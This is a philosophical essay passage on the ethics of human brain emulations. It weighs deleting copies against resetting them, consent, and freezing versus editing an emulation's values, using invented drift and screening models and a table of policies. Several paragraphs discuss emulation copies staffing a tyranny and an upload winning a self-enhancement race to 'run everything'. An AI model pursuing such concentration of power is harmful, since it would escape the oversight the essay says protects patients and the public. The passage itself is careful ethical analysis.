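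Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't justify deleting copies as self-defence, since many of those copies posed no threat and the company created the danger by building Emma. Backups don't solve the problem, because the company would have to decide when to make them and how to avoid eventually destroying them too. Running a backup to make up for deleting a copy would also create another person for the company's own purposes.

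Consent looks more promising. Members of Shulman's groups accept deletion because they care about the group's aims or because they don't think of deletion as death. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she would die. If the first view is right, a copy that loses a day may be no worse off than someone who can't remember a night of drinking. Hanson adds that an emulation could agree to the terms of its copies' lives before making them.

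Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give valid consent. Her makers would need her consent before they began shaping her into someone who consents, and they deceive her too thoroughly for it to be informed. Her mind also changes so much that agreement at one stage may not carry over to the next. These objections are weaker in Ana's case, because she was an adult before she became an emulation and could study the terms beforehand. But the copy that faces deletion on Sunday night has memories that the Ana who signed lacked. It may have promised a dying patient that it would come back on Monday. If the copy asks to continue and the hospital deletes it anyway, the hospital is enforcing one self's wishes against another's, which seems much harder to defend after a year than after a day.

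The hospital might try to make Ana sincerely love having her values frozen. Bradley and Saad discuss a similar case from Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in which makers design a conscious spacecraft to want to dive into the Sun for science and to regard the mission as an expression of its deepest values. Bradley and Saad object that makers who do this may deny a mind the chance to reflect on its values and change them. If the makers do allow it that chance, they can't be sure it will keep wanting what they designed it to want.

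Someone who doubts that emulations are conscious still has to consider the risk that they are. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human being's below 1 per cent. If a hospital resets 1,000 copies every week, it deletes 52,000 a year, and even at 1 per cent the expected number with such interests is 520. Whether each deletion is as bad as a death depends on disputed questions about survival, but the hospital would need a very good reason to run the risk.

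Bradley and Saad don't claim such a reason is impossible, and they don't want anyone to release dangerous emulations. Their objections also apply more strongly to controlling what Ana thinks than to controlling what she does. Hospitals already limit what human doctors may prescribe without forbidding them to change their minds.

### Trust, copies and competition

If Ana's values wander, other people bear much of the risk. Her patients trust her because of how she has behaved so far, and each edit makes that record less relevant. Testing a saved state of her mind can show what she is like in that state, but not what she will be like after fifty edits.

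Shulman's example of inspectors shows how stable values could be useful. Two countries that distrust each other want to ban a dangerous technology. Each contributes copies of an emulation it trusts to a joint inspection team, which runs inside a program that both sides can examine. The inspectors can send only short, public messages, and they return regularly to their saved states, so neither country has to fear that they will leak its secrets. The plan would fail if an inspector's loyalties could shift during the job.

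But the same method could support a tyranny. A government could staff its police and army with identical copies and assign one to watch every resident. Shulman adds that such a government might be more willing to start a war. Ordinary people would see a retaliatory strike that destroyed 90 per cent of the population as a disaster, whereas copies that expect deletion anyway might see only a need for more hardware. So stable values make an emulation predictable, but others benefit only if those values are decent. Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that if uploads compete to enhance themselves, the winner could run everything, and the losers would include most other uploads as well as biological people.

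Copying can spread a mistake widely. Suppose an edit has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting whoever makes it. If 1,000 copies of Ana each choose their own edit, about 50 will be corrupted, and the other 950 can notice. If she edits herself first and is then copied 1,000 times, the expected number of corrupted copies is still 50, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 are corrupted. A flawed frozen template causes the same problem every time someone copies it.

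A population's values can also change even if no member's values do. Suppose one in a thousand copies of Ana cares only about work, and employers' preferences raise the ratio of these copies to the others by 10 per cent a month. They will outnumber the others after about six years and make up about 99 per cent of the population after ten. Shulman worries that if wages fell to the bare cost of running an emulation, such competition would also force other emulations to accept edits that raised productivity at the risk of insanity or altered values. Hanson thinks property rights and contracts could handle most of the problems that Shulman wants shared values to solve. They might well prevent theft and fraud among Ana's copies, but they would not stop employers from preferring the copies that care only about work.

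Some changes also remove the wish to reverse them. Fabiano gives the example of Steve, who makes himself less violent. He then feels less outrage at injustice, and world poverty bothers him less. He would have hated this result before the change, but now he won't undo it because outrage seems to him too much like violence.

Letting values wander can therefore end with some of them frozen. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of giving Ana a value she would never again agree to change, she would have about a 63 per cent chance of acquiring at least one such value over a hundred edits. Any value fixed this way would be one that nobody had chosen to preserve.

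### An illustration of drift

A simple model, with invented numbers, helps to show when editing beats freezing. Suppose Ana's values start 5 units from those she would endorse on reflection. Each edit moves them 0.1 closer on average, but also adds a random error, with a variance of 0.25, in each of k independent respects. These might include her patience, her honesty and her concern for strangers. For up to 50 edits,

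expected squared distance after n edits = (5 − 0.1n)² + 0.25kn.

The first term shrinks as she improves, and the second grows as the errors add up. Squaring the distance makes one large error count for more than several small ones. If she freezes her values at the start, the result stays at 25, so any result below 25 is better than freezing.

| Edits | Errors in 1 respect | Errors in 4 respects | Errors in 10 respects |
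|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 18.5 | 26 | 41 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 31.25 | 68.75 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 50 | 125 |

If each edit disturbs only one respect, Ana does best by stopping after 37 or 38 edits, at about 10.9, because beyond that the errors grow faster than she improves. If each edit disturbs four or more respects, even the first edit leaves her worse off on average than freezing. The outcome depends heavily on how much an edit changes by accident, which was the subject of Yudkowsky's argument about the balance of the brain.

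If better tools let Ana halve the typical size of each error, its variance would fall to a quarter. Ten edits with errors in ten respects would then give 22.25, slightly better than freezing.

The model leaves out several things that favour freezing. It treats errors as independent, although one bad edit could damage the judgement she uses to choose the next. It also leaves out competition and the chance that she will acquire a value she refuses to change, which would stop her average progress. Finally, it gives every respect the same importance, but a small loss of compassion might matter more than a large loss of patience.

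The model also leaves out considerations that favour editing. It assumes frozen values stay fixed, although ordinary drift would continue if only edits were banned. It also assumes the target stays still. If new circumstances moved the target one unit further away, the figure for freezing would be 36 instead of 25. The model also leaves out any wrong the hospital does to Ana by freezing her values.

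The most questionable assumption is that there is a single set of values she would endorse on reflection. If reflection could lead her to several quite different sets, as Carlsmith suspects, the distance we measure would depend on which set we chose, and an edit might bring her closer to one and further from another.

### What an imperfect test is worth

Ana could also screen her edits, rejecting those that look bad before she makes them. Suppose, again for illustration, that 20 per cent of the edits she considers would be growth, and that a test passes 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposed edits:

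| | Growth | Not growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Passed by the test | 180 | 160 | 340 |

share of passed edits that are growth = 180 ÷ 340, or about 53 per cent.

The test raises the share of edits that are growth from 20 per cent to 53 per cent, but nearly half of those that pass are still not growth. Whether using the test is better than freezing depends on how much harm the bad edits do. Suppose each edit that is growth gains one unit of value and every other edit loses one, which is pessimistic because some of the others would be harmless. Making every proposed edit then loses 600 units, freezing gains nothing, and making only the edits that pass gains 20. If each bad edit instead loses two units, making only the edits that pass loses 140, and freezing is better.

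A second test with the same accuracy would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Of the edits that passed both tests, 162 would be growth and 32 would not, so growth would make up about 84 per cent. Even if each bad edit did two units of harm, Ana would gain 98 units overall. But two colleagues who trained in the same hospital may overlook the same faults, so a second opinion will usually help less than this.

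The source of the proposals also matters. If Ana took her ideas from companies selling edits, only 5 per cent of the proposed edits might be growth. Growth would then make up only 19 per cent of the edits that passed the same single test. She would gain more from a better source of proposals than from a slightly stricter test.

### Between freezing and wandering

Ana has options between keeping her values forever and accepting every change that appeals to her. She can make edits slowly, keep them reversible, try only a few at a time and let other people review them.

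Slowness gives others time to notice problems and Ana more chances to correct course. But an emulation that runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain would wait nearly three years, by its own clock, for a review that took its human colleagues a day. It could pause or slow down in the meantime, but it would get less work done. Competitors might not wait. Shulman mentions economic models in which an economy of emulations could double in size every few weeks. If two countries' economies started at equal size, and one doubled every four weeks while the other stood still for a 12-week review, the second would end up an eighth the size of the first.

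Bradley and Saad answer a similar argument, that a company must mistreat its emulations because less scrupulous rivals will otherwise win. They point out that it is partly self-fulfilling, since each company that accepts it gives the others more reason to hurry. This is a good reason to seek an agreement on slower editing, but a careful hospital would still have to decide what to do if the others refuse.

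Being able to undo a bad edit reduces its harm. In the screening example, suppose each bad edit does two units of harm, but the hospital notices half of them early enough to undo the damage. The loss of 140 then becomes a gain of 20. But the hospital must be able to act without the edited Ana's agreement, because she may refuse, as Steve did. Ana could give it that power before the edit, for a limited period. Restoring an old backup would also erase what she had learned since, so undoing only the bad edit would be better if her software allowed it.

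Ana can more easily work out what an edit has done if she makes one edit at a time. If she makes ten at once and her colleagues find her colder, they won't know which edit was responsible, and testing every combination would take 1,024 copies. She could also limit how many copies adopt a new edit. If ten copies try it for a year while 990 do not, most will still have the old values and can say what seems to be missing in the ten. Each of the ten should be free to refuse, because they take the risk for the rest.

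Outside reviewers can see what Ana has stopped noticing, but if they share her faults they may also stop her from growing. One safeguard is to let a rejected proposal go, after a fixed time, to a different panel that includes people her current values disadvantage. Another is to make any freeze temporary. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep a society's options open, though he says he has not vetted his proposals deeply. Ana's freeze should end automatically unless people whose values are not frozen vote to renew it, because anyone under the freeze has had their opinion of it frozen too.

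The hospital could also let Ana's values change and limit her power while they do. After a major edit, she might stop prescribing until she had passed a new test, or agree not to copy herself for six months. Dearnaley suggests making an upload's special abilities subject to similar conditions, such as loss of mental privacy or close supervision by a trustworthy AI. Some of his conditions would be severe, and Bradley and Saad would count a permanent limit on her development as stunting. A temporary limit on prescribing seems much milder, because it protects patients without restricting what she can think about.

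These policies place their costs on different people.

| Policy | The emulation | Her copies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on value edits | Keeps errors she might have corrected, and still drifts | Start with the same errors | Can predict her for a time, but suffer from her existing faults |
| Regular resets | Loses what she learns and the people she gets to know | Face deletion | Can rely on her, for good or ill |
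| Unlimited editing | May lose what she cared about without missing it | May inherit a bad edit or lose their work to a keener copy | Cannot rely on earlier tests |
| Slow, reversible edits with outside review | Waits, and gives up some privacy | Run the trials | Spend time on reviews and suffer from mistakes they miss |
| Free editing with limited power | Gives up some work and influence | May have to wait to exist | Have less of her help for a while |

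The case for restricting Ana grows with the number of people a mistake could harm. If she lives alone on her own computer, has no copies and controls nothing important, a bad edit will mostly harm her and her later self, and a cooling-off period may be enough. If 1,000 copies of her run a national health service, her patients have a strong claim to review any edit before all the copies adopt it. The health service also has an interest in the decision, because it might profit from a doctor who never gets upset and never asks to go home. It should therefore not be the only reviewer, whether she wants to edit her values or its managers want to freeze them.
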